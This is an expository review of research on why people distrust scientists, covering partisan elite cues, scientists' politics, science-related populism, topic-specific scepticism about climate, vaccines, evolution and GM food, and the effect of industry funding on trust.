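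Conservatives distrust scientists in some countries but not in others, which suggests that conservative beliefs alone don't cause distrust. Cologna and colleagues suggest that political leaders' attitudes may explain the pattern better, because right-wing parties have encouraged doubts about scientists in some countries and left-wing parties may have done so in others. The political scientist Ben Seyd reviewed national and international surveys and also concluded that trust is polarised only in certain countries.

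The international evidence for the role of leaders is still indirect. Some of the national samples had only a few hundred people, too few to detect a weak link between politics and trust. "Left" and "right" also mean different things in different countries. Cologna and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results. A stronger test would measure what each country's leaders had said about scientists and check whether those statements predicted which side distrusted scientists.

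### How a leader's opinion could turn into distrust

An elite cue is a signal to followers from a party leader or other prominent person about which position their side takes. Cues about a vaccine booster, for example, could divide trust in a health agency in four steps.

1. **Leaders take sides.** One party's leaders support the agency's recommendation, and the other party's leaders call it government overreach.
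2. **The media report the quarrel.** People who will never read the agency's evidence learn which party is for the booster and which is against it.
3. **Followers adopt their side's position.** *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes party signals as mental shortcuts, which people use because they cannot judge the science themselves. The shortcut saves effort, but voters may use it mechanically, with little regard for accuracy.
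4. **Trust in the experts follows.** A parent who now thinks the booster is useless has to explain why the agency recommends it. The easiest explanation is that the agency is incompetent or dishonest.

The last step does not require the parent to be irrational. Suppose two parents both think there is an 80% chance that the agency is reliable. A reliable agency gives the right advice 90% of the time, and an unreliable one is right only half the time. After listening to their parties, one parent thinks there is an 80% chance that the booster is worth having, and the other thinks the chance is 20%. The agency then recommends it. The chance that a reliable agency would do so is

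for the first parent: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

for the second parent: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

An unreliable agency would recommend it with a probability of 0.5 in either case. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agency is reliable becomes

for the first parent: 0.8 × 0.74 / (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 86%

for the second parent: 0.8 × 0.26 / (0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 68%

The same advice raised one parent's trust in the agency and lowered the other's, even though both started with the same opinion of it. Each new recommendation that the political parties disagree on can widen the gap. Political leaders could divide opinion about a chatbot in the same way.

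If cues matter this much, trust should split only when leaders do, and trust in medical scientists fits this pattern. The survey researcher Cary Funk says in Undark's *The Uncertain Resiliency of Public Trust in Science* (2025) that views of them were not particularly divided by politics before the pandemic. Republican confidence in scientists then fell while politicians were fighting over masks, lockdowns and vaccines. But the measures began at the same time as the political fight, so they may have lowered trust directly. Someone who lost a business in a lockdown could resent the experts who recommended it without any cue from a party leader. Kathleen Hall Jamieson argues that people often object to policies based on science rather than to the science itself.

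People who follow politics closely should also be the most divided, because they hear the most cues from political elites. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who took in more news were more sceptical of climate change, but that news exposure made no difference to their views on evolution. Elite cues therefore seem to shape only some doubts about science, perhaps because people can learn to reject evolution at church rather than from politicians.

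### Which came first on climate change

Politicians also follow public opinion, so a match between leaders' and voters' views does not show who influenced whom. One way to find out is to track both over time and see which moves first. Researchers can fit an equation such as

scepticism now = a + b × earlier scepticism + c × earlier cues + error

and then a second one that predicts cues from earlier scepticism. If past cues help to predict scepticism, but past scepticism does not help to predict cues, the cues probably came first.

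Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, studied the order in which climate scepticism and its possible causes changed in the United States. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into quarterly measures of scepticism from 2001 to 2014 and yearly measures from 1986 to 2014. They used automated methods to track possible causes over the same years, including what politicians from each party were saying in the news.

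The most consistent predictor of scepticism among Republicans was what *Democratic* leaders said. When more of them spoke up for climate science in the news, Republican scepticism later rose. According to Big Think, changes in public opinion did not predict changes in what leaders said. Merkley and Stecula also showed nearly 3,000 adults a statement about the scientific consensus on climate change, together with a message from a Republican or a Democrat, and the results supported the same conclusion. Earlier research found a similar effect among people other than Republicans before the Iraq War.

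This changes the third step of the mechanism, because followers may learn where their side stands by watching the other side and moving away from it. A politician who champions climate scientists could therefore lead people who dislike that politician to trust the scientists less.

The polls show the order of events more clearly than they show the cause. A proposed carbon tax, for example, could make Democrats talk more about the climate and also make Republicans more sceptical, because Republicans expect to pay for it. The experiment provides better evidence of cause because the researchers chose the cues themselves. However, the polls and the experiment both measured beliefs about climate change, so they do not show whether trust in climate scientists also fell.

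Other researchers blame companies and Republican politicians. Rod Abhari, who studies digital media and trust, told Undark that conservative scepticism results from deliberate politicisation by corporations and Republican pundits. Gauchat told Pearson that from the mid-1990s some politicians saw that they could mobilise people who were angry at universities, partly over their cost, by casting academics as villains. Merkley and Stecula argue in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that there is little evidence that the industry's misinformation campaign "directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way". These accounts are compatible, because a campaign could have won over Republican politicians without reaching many voters, and praise from Democrats may have put Republicans off mainly because the parties already disagreed about climate science.

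### *Nature* endorses Joe Biden

Scientists sometimes take political sides publicly. Before the 2020 presidential election, the journals *Nature*, *Scientific American* and *The Lancet* endorsed Joe Biden, as did 81 American Nobel laureates. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how learning about *Nature*'s endorsement affects people's trust. In the summer of 2021, a random half of 4,260 American adults read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. The table shows how much reading the summary of the endorsement changed people's ratings, in standard deviations.

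| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

A drop of 0.85 would move someone from the middle of the range to about the 20th percentile, and a drop of 0.13 only to about the 45th. All four effects on Trump supporters were statistically significant, but only the first effect on Biden supporters was. *Nature* therefore lost far more trust among Trump supporters than it gained among Biden supporters, and its endorsement did not noticeably change anyone's opinion of the two candidates.

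The endorsement also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles from several sources about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the design asked for *Nature*'s article, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so these participants had a practical reason to want good information.

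Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure that it had. This suggests that they lost trust because they learned something new about the journal. If the message had only made them feel more partisan, their expectations should not have mattered.

The endorsement's effect on trust in scientists as a group was much smaller, and too small to explain much of the existing divide. Trump supporters who had not heard about the endorsement rated American scientists 0.76 standard deviations lower than Biden supporters did on being well informed, and 0.94 lower on being unbiased. Zhang measured trust only once, minutes after people read the message, so the effect may have faded. Many voters also never heard about the real endorsement.

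Supporting a policy seems less likely to damage scientists' credibility than supporting a candidate. Zhang cites an experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists who advocated particular policies lost little or no credibility.

### Scientists' own politics

Scientists lean to the left. Herrick and colleagues sorted the British public into seven groups by their values, and polled 142 people who work in science to see which groups they belonged to. About 65% of these scientists belonged to the two most left-leaning groups, compared with 33% of the public. The three most socially conservative groups make up 48% of the public but only 20% of the scientists. With only 142 scientists, the 65% could be off by about eight points even if the sample were random, but the gap with the public is 32 points. The Financial Times' *The politics of trust in science* reports that American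 academics who donate to political campaigns overwhelmingly favour Democrats, although donors may be more partisan than their colleagues.

Conservatives can make a reasonable case for caution on this basis. Naomi Oreskes's argument for diversity among scientists applies to their politics as well as their race and gender. A layperson who cannot check a finding may sensibly trust it less if nearly everyone who could have challenged it wanted it to be true.

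The role of science in government also changed in the 1970s, when American agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency began to rely on scientists to decide what companies could do. Gauchat suggests that conservatives may have lost trust because they generally oppose such regulation. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Who's Afraid to Share Science in Their Listserv?* similarly thinks that scientists became "a vehicle for pushing policy that Democrats agreed with". On this account, conservatives could come to see scientists as opponents even if no scientist's politics had changed.

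The biologist Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society and a member of the Labour Party, told the Financial Times that scientists earn trust through rigorous thinking and results that anyone can replicate, whatever their politics. This defence is stronger for some fields than for others. A physicist's politics have little bearing on measurements of a particle's mass, but a social psychologist's politics could influence which questions seem worth asking and which answers seem surprising. The defence is also stronger for findings than for policy advice. Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but whether that is worth the lost schooling depends partly on values, and scientists' values differ from the public's.

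*Public perception of scientists* (Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum, 2023) reports an experiment on how people react to a scientist's political party. In March 2020, 1,005 American adults chose between pairs of fictional scientists for a post advising local government. Half of them, picked at random, saw each scientist's party. On average, they preferred independents. Democrats liked independents about as much as fellow Democrats, while Republicans favoured only Republican scientists. Seeing the party also made participants pay less attention to the scientists' field and workplace. Party mattered less when participants rated how qualified the scientists were, so people apparently treat it more as a sign of whose side a scientist is on than of skill.

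Scientists' politics are probably a cause of distrust, but they cannot explain why Republican confidence fell sharply when it did, between April 2020 and December 2021, because scientists did not move sharply to the left in that period. Scientists' leanings may matter most when a dispute draws attention to them. Mills and St. Clair (2025), in *The Strange New Politics of Science*, argue that popular explanations such as ignorance, "anti-science" attitudes and manipulation by special interests are each partly true, but that none explains the divide. They think political identity shapes trust in science, and that trust in science increasingly shapes political identity.

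### Common sense against the academic elite

Some people distrust scientists because they think ordinary people know better. The communication researchers Niels Mede and Mike Schäfer called this view science-related populism in 2020. The following year, with Tobias Füchslin, they published a scale to measure it, which has two statements for each of four beliefs:

- ordinary people are honest and have common sense;
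- scientists are out for themselves and in league with politicians and business;
- ordinary people should have a say in what scientists study;
- common sense and life experience are a better guide to the truth than scientific studies.

People rate their agreement from 1 to 5, and their score is the *lowest* of their averages for the four beliefs. Someone who scores 5 on the first three beliefs and 1 on the last gets a 1, although their overall average is 4. Mede and Schäfer use the lowest average because a populist has to hold all four beliefs. Many people who would like a say in research priorities still accept what the studies find.

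Political populists believe that a corrupt elite has taken power that belongs to the people, and science-related populists believe that an elite has taken the right to say what is true. The two beliefs often go together, but a person can despise politicians and still trust immunologists. Partisans may be happy to defer to a professor who supports their side, whereas a consistent science-related populist would give no professor's opinion special weight.

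In Britain, hostility to institutions seems to predict distrust of science better than being on the right does. "Traditional Conservatives" are among the most right-leaning British groups in the survey by Herrick and colleagues, and a third of them think science is too concerned with political and social causes. Yet they trust scientists more than the average Briton does, because they respect institutions and credentials. The least trusting group, the "Sceptical Scrollers", are young, urban people who have lost faith in institutions and look for the truth online. About 30% of them have little or no trust in science, compared with 16% of the more right-leaning "Dissenting Disruptors".

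Probably few people hold all four of the beliefs that make up science-related populism. Mede, Schäfer and their colleagues found that only a minority of people in a Swiss survey had strong populist attitudes. In the King's College London survey, 27% of Britons, and 50% of Reform supporters, thought scientists conspire with politicians and businesses, which is close to one of the scale's eight statements. The share who hold all four beliefs can be no larger than the share who hold any one of them.

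Cologna and colleagues found that people with stronger science-related populist attitudes trusted scientists less. This link is partly true by definition, because anyone who agrees that scientists are out for themselves is already rating them low on benevolence. The populist belief in common sense is more informative, because a person could think scientists are honest and well-meaning but still prefer the judgement of people with experience of ordinary life.

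People who favour social hierarchies also tend to trust scientists less. Psychologists call this preference social dominance orientation and define it as support for some groups dominating others they regard as inferior. Cologna and colleagues suggest that these people trust scientists less, despite the profession's high standing, because they see universities as places that weaken social hierarchies. The link is small (β = −0.098). People whose social dominance orientation is one standard deviation higher score about 0.07 points lower on the five-point trust scale.

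## Why do people reject some scientific findings and accept others?

People can trust scientists in general and still reject a particular finding. Climate change, vaccines, evolution and GM food each have their own sceptics, who differ in their politics, religion, fears and knowledge.

### One doubt at a time

In 2014, Pew found that 37% of American adults thought GM foods were safe to eat, compared with 88% of scientists connected to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. More than 80% of Americans have at least some confidence in the leaders of science, so at least four in ten must have had some confidence in scientists without sharing most scientists' view of GM food.

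*How to distinguish climate sceptics, antivaxxers, and persistent sceptics* (Clulow and Reiner, 2024) found that most sceptics doubted either climate change or vaccines, but not both. It used representative surveys from February 2021 in eight countries, including China, India and the United States.

Doubts about climate change and vaccines also seem to have different sources. In three studies reported in *Not all skepticism is equal* (2018), Rutjens, Sutton and van der Lee linked doubts about climate change to political ideology but not to religion, and doubts about vaccines to religion but not to political ideology. All their data came from North America, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Scepticism takes many forms* (2017).

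A later survey of 5,973 people, which Rutjens, Sengupta and colleagues, in *Science Skepticism Across 24 Countries*, describe, looked further afield. Participants rated one statement on each topic from 1 to 7:

- human carbon dioxide emissions cause climate change;
- vaccinations cause autism;
- genetic modification of food is safe and reliable;
- human beings developed from earlier species of animals.

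The researchers scored the answers so that 7 always meant the most scepticism. French participants averaged 5.7 on GM food but below 2.4 on every other topic. Egyptians were the most sceptical about evolution, at 5.8, yet they doubted climate change less than the average participant did. Turks had the most faith in science of all 24 nationalities but were still unusually wary of GM food.

The table shows how much more sceptical a person with the highest possible score on each predictor would be than a person with the lowest, if they were alike in everything else the survey measured. For example, each step towards conservatism on a ten-point scale went with 0.139 points more scepticism about climate change, so the nine steps from one end to the other add up to about 1.3 points. A dash means the link was not statistically significant at the 1% level.

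| Predictor | Climate change | Vaccines | GM food | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political conservatism | +1.3 | +0.4 | – | +0.5 |
| Religious orthodoxy | – | – | – | +2.1 |
| Spirituality | – | +0.4 | – | – |
| Moral concern about purity | – | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Scientific literacy | – | −0.9 | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| Faith in science | −0.8 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| Belief that government corrupts science | +0.6 | +0.2 | – | – |
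| Belief that companies corrupt science | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 | – |

The figures for vaccines are small partly because few participants believed that vaccines cause autism, which left little variation to explain. The samples were also unusual, since two-thirds of participants were men and the Americans were less sceptical about climate change than the average for all 24 countries. The country averages are therefore rough, but the differences between topics are large enough to take seriously.

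### Climate change: politics

Hornsey, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*, combined 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries. These are some of the correlations with believing in climate change:

- 0.49 for thinking that nature is fragile and needs protection;
- 0.37 for trust in scientists;
- 0.30 for supporting a left-leaning party;
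- −0.30 for belief in free markets;
- 0.25 for scoring well on tests of knowledge;
- 0.15 for describing oneself as liberal or left-wing;
- 0.12 for education;
- 0.05 for having experienced extreme weather.

Hornsey and colleagues found that belief in climate change correlates twice as strongly with party as with ideology, and concluded that this belief depends more on identifying with a party than on ideology. This fits the evidence that people take cues from party leaders, but the two correlations are not quite comparable. The figure for party came from American and Australian polls, while the figure for ideology included a survey of 32 countries. Climate change may be less politically divisive in most of those countries, which would weaken the correlation with ideology. In the 24-country survey, Rutjens and colleagues found that the link between conservatism and climate scepticism was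 strongest in the United States and Canada.

The last two rows of the table show that people who think science is corrupt doubt different findings depending on whether they blame government or companies. Those who blame government are more sceptical about climate change, while those who blame companies are less sceptical about it. For GM food, only suspicion of companies is linked to people's views.

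### Vaccines: conspiracies, needles and spirituality

*The Psychological Roots of Anti-Vaccination Attitudes* (Hornsey, Harris and Fielding, 2018) surveyed 5,323 people in 24 countries in 2016 about their worries over the safety and effectiveness of vaccines. The best predictor of these worries was belief in four conspiracy theories, about the death of Princess Diana, the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the 9/11 attacks and a secret "New World Order". None of the theories was about health, yet belief in them had a 0.33 correlation with worries about vaccines. In the United States, Britain, Germany and three other rich Western countries, these beliefs accounted for 17–27% of the variation in attitudes to vaccines. The link was much weaker in parts of Asia and South America.

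Such people are hard to reassure with a message about scientific consensus. A parent who thinks powerful groups routinely deceive the public may see every official body recommending a booster as evidence of a plot. Worries about vaccines could also come before belief in conspiracies, since a worried parent who searches online may find conspiracy theories about other things.

Three other traits predicted worries about vaccines less strongly: reactance, or dislike of being told what to do (r = 0.24); disgust at blood and needles (r = 0.20); and favouring individualism and social hierarchy (r = 0.19). Education did not predict these worries (r = −0.01).

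Knowledge of science did make a difference in the survey by Rutjens and colleagues. The two surveys measured different things, which may explain why their results conflict. Someone who knows some biology may reject the claim that vaccines cause autism and still worry about side effects, and years of education don't reliably show how much science a person knows.

Spirituality also predicts doubts about vaccines. *Spirituality and religiosity contribute to ongoing COVID-19 vaccination rates* describes spirituality as individual belief guided by intuition, unlike the institutional beliefs of a religion. In a survey of 1,256 people reported in *Going against the Herd*, those who saw spirituality as a source of knowledge had more negative attitudes to vaccination. A preference for alternative over conventional medicine was a stronger predictor, and was associated with about half the odds of a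 favourable attitude (odds ratio 0.49). These people may reject vaccines as part of a wider preference for what they consider natural healing.

### Evolution: religious belief

The strongest link in the table is between religious orthodoxy and scepticism about evolution. Rutjens and colleagues measured orthodoxy by agreement with statements such as that God is defined once and for all. The link was significant in 20 of the 24 countries, but orthodox believers were not reliably more sceptical about the other three topics.

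A religious person may know what biologists say about human origins and disagree with it. McPhetres and Zuckerman (2018), in *Religiosity predicts negative attitudes towards science and lower levels of science literacy*, analysed science quizzes that 4,627 Americans took between 2006 and 2016. Religiosity correlated with the full score at −0.28. When the researchers removed the questions about evolution, the big bang and continental drift, the correlation fell to −0.16. After they also controlled for education, income, region and other differences, only a very small link remained (β = −0.04). Much of religious people's apparent ignorance of science is therefore disagreement about a few questions, or the result of other differences between religious and non-religious Americans.

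In the United States, religious people tend to have slightly less favourable attitudes to science in general. According to *Religious Americans Have Less Positive Attitudes Toward Science* (2020), this pattern is inconsistent elsewhere, and in some countries religious people have more favourable attitudes.

### GM food: knowledge and naturalness

Scientific knowledge matters most for attitudes to GM food. Sturgis and colleagues note that the link between knowledge and attitudes varies with the topic. For GM food, the link was significant in 17 of the 24 countries Rutjens and colleagues studied. But knowledge made no difference in France and Romania, the most sceptical countries, and in Israel people who knew more science were more sceptical.

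Moral concern about purity comes next among people's own values. The survey measured it partly by asking whether some acts are wrong because they are unnatural. People can hold this view and accept that GM food has harmed nobody, but they could not express both views by rating the survey's statement that the technology is "safe and reliable". Conservatism made no reliable difference, so people can disagree with scientists for reasons other than party politics.

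In 2019, the psychologist Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that the strongest opponents of GM food in a representative American sample knew the least about science and genetics but thought they understood GM food the best. They found similar results in France and Germany and for gene therapy, but not for climate change. In a 2022 follow-up, Nicholas Light, Fernbach and colleagues studied seven issues on which scientists largely agree, as well as COVID-19 vaccines and restrictions. They again found that the strongest opponents of the scientific view knew little but were highly confident in their knowledge.

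In the British survey by Fonseca and colleagues, strong supporters of genetic science were also unusually confident, so opponents differ from them in how little they know. None of these surveys shows that overconfidence causes opposition. A person might first dislike GM food for moral reasons, then read a few websites that support that view and come away feeling well informed.

### Rejecting a finding to avoid its consequences

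Many people may reject a finding because they dislike what it would require of them. If climate change is real, governments may have to regulate industry. If a vaccine works, a parent who hates needles has to watch a child get an injection. Denying the finding removes the reason to act. Hornsey and colleagues therefore think researchers should ask why people would *want* to reject the evidence.

The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion" in 2014. In one experiment, Republicans read a scientific statement about rising temperatures and a proposed remedy. When the remedy relied on the free market, 55% agreed with the statement, but when it involved government regulation, only 22% did. The remedy made no difference to Democrats. This is the most direct evidence for the idea, because the statement was the same in both cases. But Americans also associate regulation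 with Democrats, so some Republicans may have reacted to a party cue rather than to the remedy itself.

The correlations with belief in free markets and disgust at needles also fit the idea, but the link with disgust is weak. It accounts for about 4% of the variation in attitudes to vaccines (0.20²). Someone can also avoid needles without persuading themselves that vaccines are dangerous.

People can also accept a finding and refuse the remedy. In the studies that Hornsey and colleagues combined, belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.38 with putting the environment before the economy in principle, but only 0.21 with supporting a carbon tax or a market in emission permits. Many people who believe in climate change apparently do not want to pay to limit it. If dislike of regulation were the main reason for doubting climate change, beliefs about the climate should match views on costly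 regulation more closely than this. The link with carbon pricing was stronger in American studies, which suggests that Americans have learned to accept or reject the finding and the remedy together.

The response to ozone depletion is a counterexample. In the 1980s, scientists showed that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. The remedy was government regulation of industry. Some manufacturers resisted it, but no large popular movement denied the science, and in 1987 countries agreed to phase the chemicals out. Substitutes were being developed and the change cost consumers little, so people may reject the science behind an unwelcome remedy only when the remedy is expensive or somebody campaigns against it.

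Evolution fits this explanation least well, since accepting it doesn't require anyone to pay a tax or get an injection. It arguably requires religious believers to give up something they value, but if "consequences" include any conflict with a person's other beliefs, the explanation can cover every case of disbelief and predicts very little. It seems most useful for findings that come with a specific, unwelcome remedy.

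### When American health authorities disagree

Since 2025, Americans have had less reason to assume that official vaccine advice reflects scientific opinion. That February, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime vaccine critic, became health secretary, which put him in charge of the main federal health agencies. In August 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended COVID-19 vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) left the decision about healthy children to parents and doctors.

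The Annenberg Center has followed a representative panel of Americans since April 2021. *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that the panel's confidence in the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health as sources of health information fell significantly in 2025. Confidence in their own healthcare providers was still high in August 2026. The timing suggests that the change of leadership contributed to the fall, though the agencies also lost several senior officials in that period, including a CDC director who was fired.

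These results do not show that Americans turned against vaccines, because people who distrust the CDC for opposite reasons would give the same survey answer. One parent may have lost confidence in the CDC because it departed from what paediatricians recommend, while another may still distrust it for recommending COVID-19 vaccines in 2021.

Older studies could ignore this difficulty. *Cognitive and Cultural Factors That Affect General Vaccination and COVID-19 Vaccination Attitudes* (Keselman, Smith and colleagues, 2022) questioned 140 Americans in 2021 and combined their trust in the CDC, two other federal agencies, universities, health associations and their own doctor into one score. This score was the best predictor of whether people had been vaccinated or planned to be. A single score made sense when these sources gave similar advice, but it would be much harder to interpret now, because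 someone who trusts them all equally still has to decide which one to follow.

### How much general trust predicts

Faith in science is the only predictor in the table linked to scepticism about all four topics. People with more of it are less sceptical about each topic, even when their politics, religion and knowledge are the same. The effect is modest, and the scale measures belief that science is the best route to the truth, which is not quite the same as trust in scientists.

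The correlation of 0.37 between trust in scientists and belief in climate change gives a sense of how often a prediction from trust would be right. If both follow a normal distribution, the share of people with above-average trust who also have above-average belief is

1/2 + arcsin(0.37)/π ≈ 62%

Among people with below-average trust, the share is 38%. Predictions based on how much someone trusts scientists are therefore more accurate than a coin toss, but they are wrong for nearly four people in ten. They would be much more accurate in some places than in others, because the studies varied so much that the true correlation probably ranges from about 0.1 to almost 0.6.

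Trust in scientists predicts the views of the most committed sceptics even less well. Clulow and Reiner found that distrust of scientists was an important predictor of doubting only climate change or only vaccines, but a significantly weaker predictor of doubting both. People who doubted both tended to distrust social institutions in general and to be on the political right. Greater trust in scientists might persuade someone who doubts only one, but it would probably have less effect on someone who distrusts institutions in general.

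## How do industry funding and conflicts of interest affect trust?

People usually trust a study less when they learn that a company paid for it or took part in it, mainly because they doubt the researchers' motives rather than their skill. Some doubt is justified, since company-funded drug trials favour the drug more often than other trials do. Most people want scientists to disclose their funders, but disclosure doesn't remove the bias and can make it worse.

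### How common the suspicion is

Research Agenda reports that in the British survey by Duffy and colleagues, 46% agreed that scientists won't publish results their funders don't like, and 16% disagreed. In the Annenberg survey, 70% of Americans had a similar suspicion, but they had to choose between two answers, while Britons could also say "neither" or "don't know". Among the 62% of Britons who took a side, 74% agreed.

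Most Britons have high trust in scientists in general, so many who suspect that funders influence scientists must still trust them. But only 42% have high trust in government scientists, not much more than the 34% for company scientists. *A review of the key issues associated with the commercialization of biobanks* cites a British survey from 2013 with a similar pattern, in which 66% had a great deal of trust or complete trust in university scientists, compared with 34% for government scientists and 32% for industry scientists.

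Government scientists do not work for shareholders, so profit cannot be the only concern. Public money can also tempt researchers. Lupia and colleagues report that 41% of Americans think scientists do whatever it takes to win grants and publish, even cutting corners, while 28% disagree.

### The same study with a different funder

Company scientists and publicly funded scientists study different things, so surveys cannot show how much the funder itself affects trust. Experiments can, by describing the same research to everyone and changing only who pays for it or carries it out. *Public opinion and trust in scientists* (Critchley, 2008) reports an experiment of this kind on stem cell research in Australia. People trusted scientists less in a private setting than in a public one, largely because they thought private scientists were more self-interested and less concerned with benefiting the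 public.

Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, studied research with several partners. They told 526 Americans about a planned study of trans fats in food and 627 others about a planned study of genetically modified grain. The partners were the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a federal health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning organisation. Each participant read about one of the 15 possible combinations and rated how fair the research would be, from 1 to 7. These are some of the average ratings:

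| Partners | Trans fats | Modified grain |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Kellogg's and the campaigners | 4.18 | 4.01 |
| All four | 4.56 | 4.80 |
| Federal agency alone | 4.91 | 4.97 |
| University alone | 5.17 | 5.05 |
| Campaigners alone | 5.42 | 5.12 |

Across all the combinations, including Kellogg's lowered the perceived fairness rating by 0.92 points for trans fats and 0.73 for grain. Including the campaigners raised it by 0.41 and 0.27 points respectively, less than half the size of the Kellogg's effect. Including the university or the agency made no significant difference.

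People who thought the trans fats research would be fairer were also more willing to use its results, for example in choosing what to eat. Each extra point of fairness went with 0.66 points more willingness, so the loss that runs through fairness is

−0.92 × 0.66 ≈ −0.61 points

The first number comes from random assignment, but the second is only a correlation. The damage could also be greater with other companies, because Besley and colleagues chose Kellogg's after students in a pilot test viewed it more favourably than similar firms.

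Most of the fairness questions were about integrity, such as whether the partners would hide unwelcome findings or slant the research towards industry. One was about benevolence, specifically whether they would keep consumers' interests in mind. None were about the scientists' skill. In their German surveys, Bromme and colleagues class dependence on funders as a failure of benevolence, though a scientist who changes a conclusion to please a funder is also being dishonest. People seem to doubt how company-funded scientists will use their expertise, but there is little sign that they doubt the expertise itself.

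### Doctors reading drug trials

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) asked 269 American internists to read short summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs. The trials varied in rigour, and each summary listed the funder as a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or mentioned no funder.

The doctors recognised good methods, but they also marked down company-funded trials. Naming a company as the funder, instead of naming no funder, lowered the odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug by 32%. Having weak methods instead of average ones lowered the odds by about as much (36%). Compared with NIH funding, company funding lowered the odds by 48%. If half of the doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, about 34% would be willing to after an otherwise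 identical company-funded trial. Doctors also rated the company-funded trials as less rigorous, although the methods were the same.

Two similar experiments found no such effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues sent Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic. The 393 psychiatrists in the analysis rated its credibility at an average of 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet they strongly agreed that drug companies can influence results (8.0 out of 10). They also rated the trial 0.81 points less credible when the new drug beat the existing one.

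In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) showed 354 French general practitioners summaries drawn from 75 real company-funded trials. They randomly assigned each doctor to see no funding information, the funder's name, or the funder's name and the authors' financial ties. Compared with no information, confidence was 0.2 points out of ten higher when the funder was named and 0.4 points lower when the authors' ties were also given. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study was designed to detect only large effects, and the second result is compatible with a loss of 1.3 points.

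The design of the American experiment may explain much of the contrast. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the internists knew that the study was about funding disclosures. Each of them also saw all three kinds of funding, which made comparison easy. The Dutch and French doctors read a single summary and did not know what the researchers were testing. Doctors probably discount company trials when something draws their attention to the funding, but many may overlook a line about it at the bottom of a page.

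### Do sponsors get the results they want?

In 2012, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 48 studies comparing company-funded research with other research. Company-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. They were also less likely to find harms, as *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes. Cochrane's 2017 update covered 75 studies and more than 8,000 trials and reached similar results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

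This difference does not prove that the company trials are misleading, because companies may simply test more promising drugs. Suppose that half of the drugs in independent trials work, and that these trials favour 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Half of all independent trials will then be favourable, and a drug with a favourable result has an 80% chance of working. If company trials are favourable 1.32 times as often, or 66% of the time, the chance that a drug with a favourable company trial works is

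if company trials flatter drugs that don't work: 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.66 ≈ 61%

if companies test better drugs, 77% of which work: 0.77 × 0.8 / 0.66 ≈ 93%

The same difference could therefore justify trusting company trials much less than independent ones, or somewhat more.

Evidence about unpublished trials supports the suspicion that unwelcome findings stay hidden. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the records that companies had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials to be positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while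 the FDA's figure was 51%. The 70% of surveyed Americans who expected unwelcome findings to stay unpublished would mostly have been right about these drugs.

Readers cannot easily spot the problem by checking a trial's quality. The 2012 Cochrane review found that company-funded studies did no worse on the usual measures of bias, but that their conclusions sometimes went beyond their data. NEJM's article adds that a company can test its treatment against a weak rival, or replace the planned main outcome with one that looks better, and still publish a large, randomised trial. So a doctor who trusts a well-designed company trial less may be making a reasonable allowance for choices that readers cannot see in the report, though it is much less clear how large that allowance should be.

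### The tobacco industry

One participant in Besley and colleagues' research wrote that a food company's involvement "makes me think of the tobacco industry and all that corruption". Tobacco companies are the best-known example of an industry using research to protect a product.

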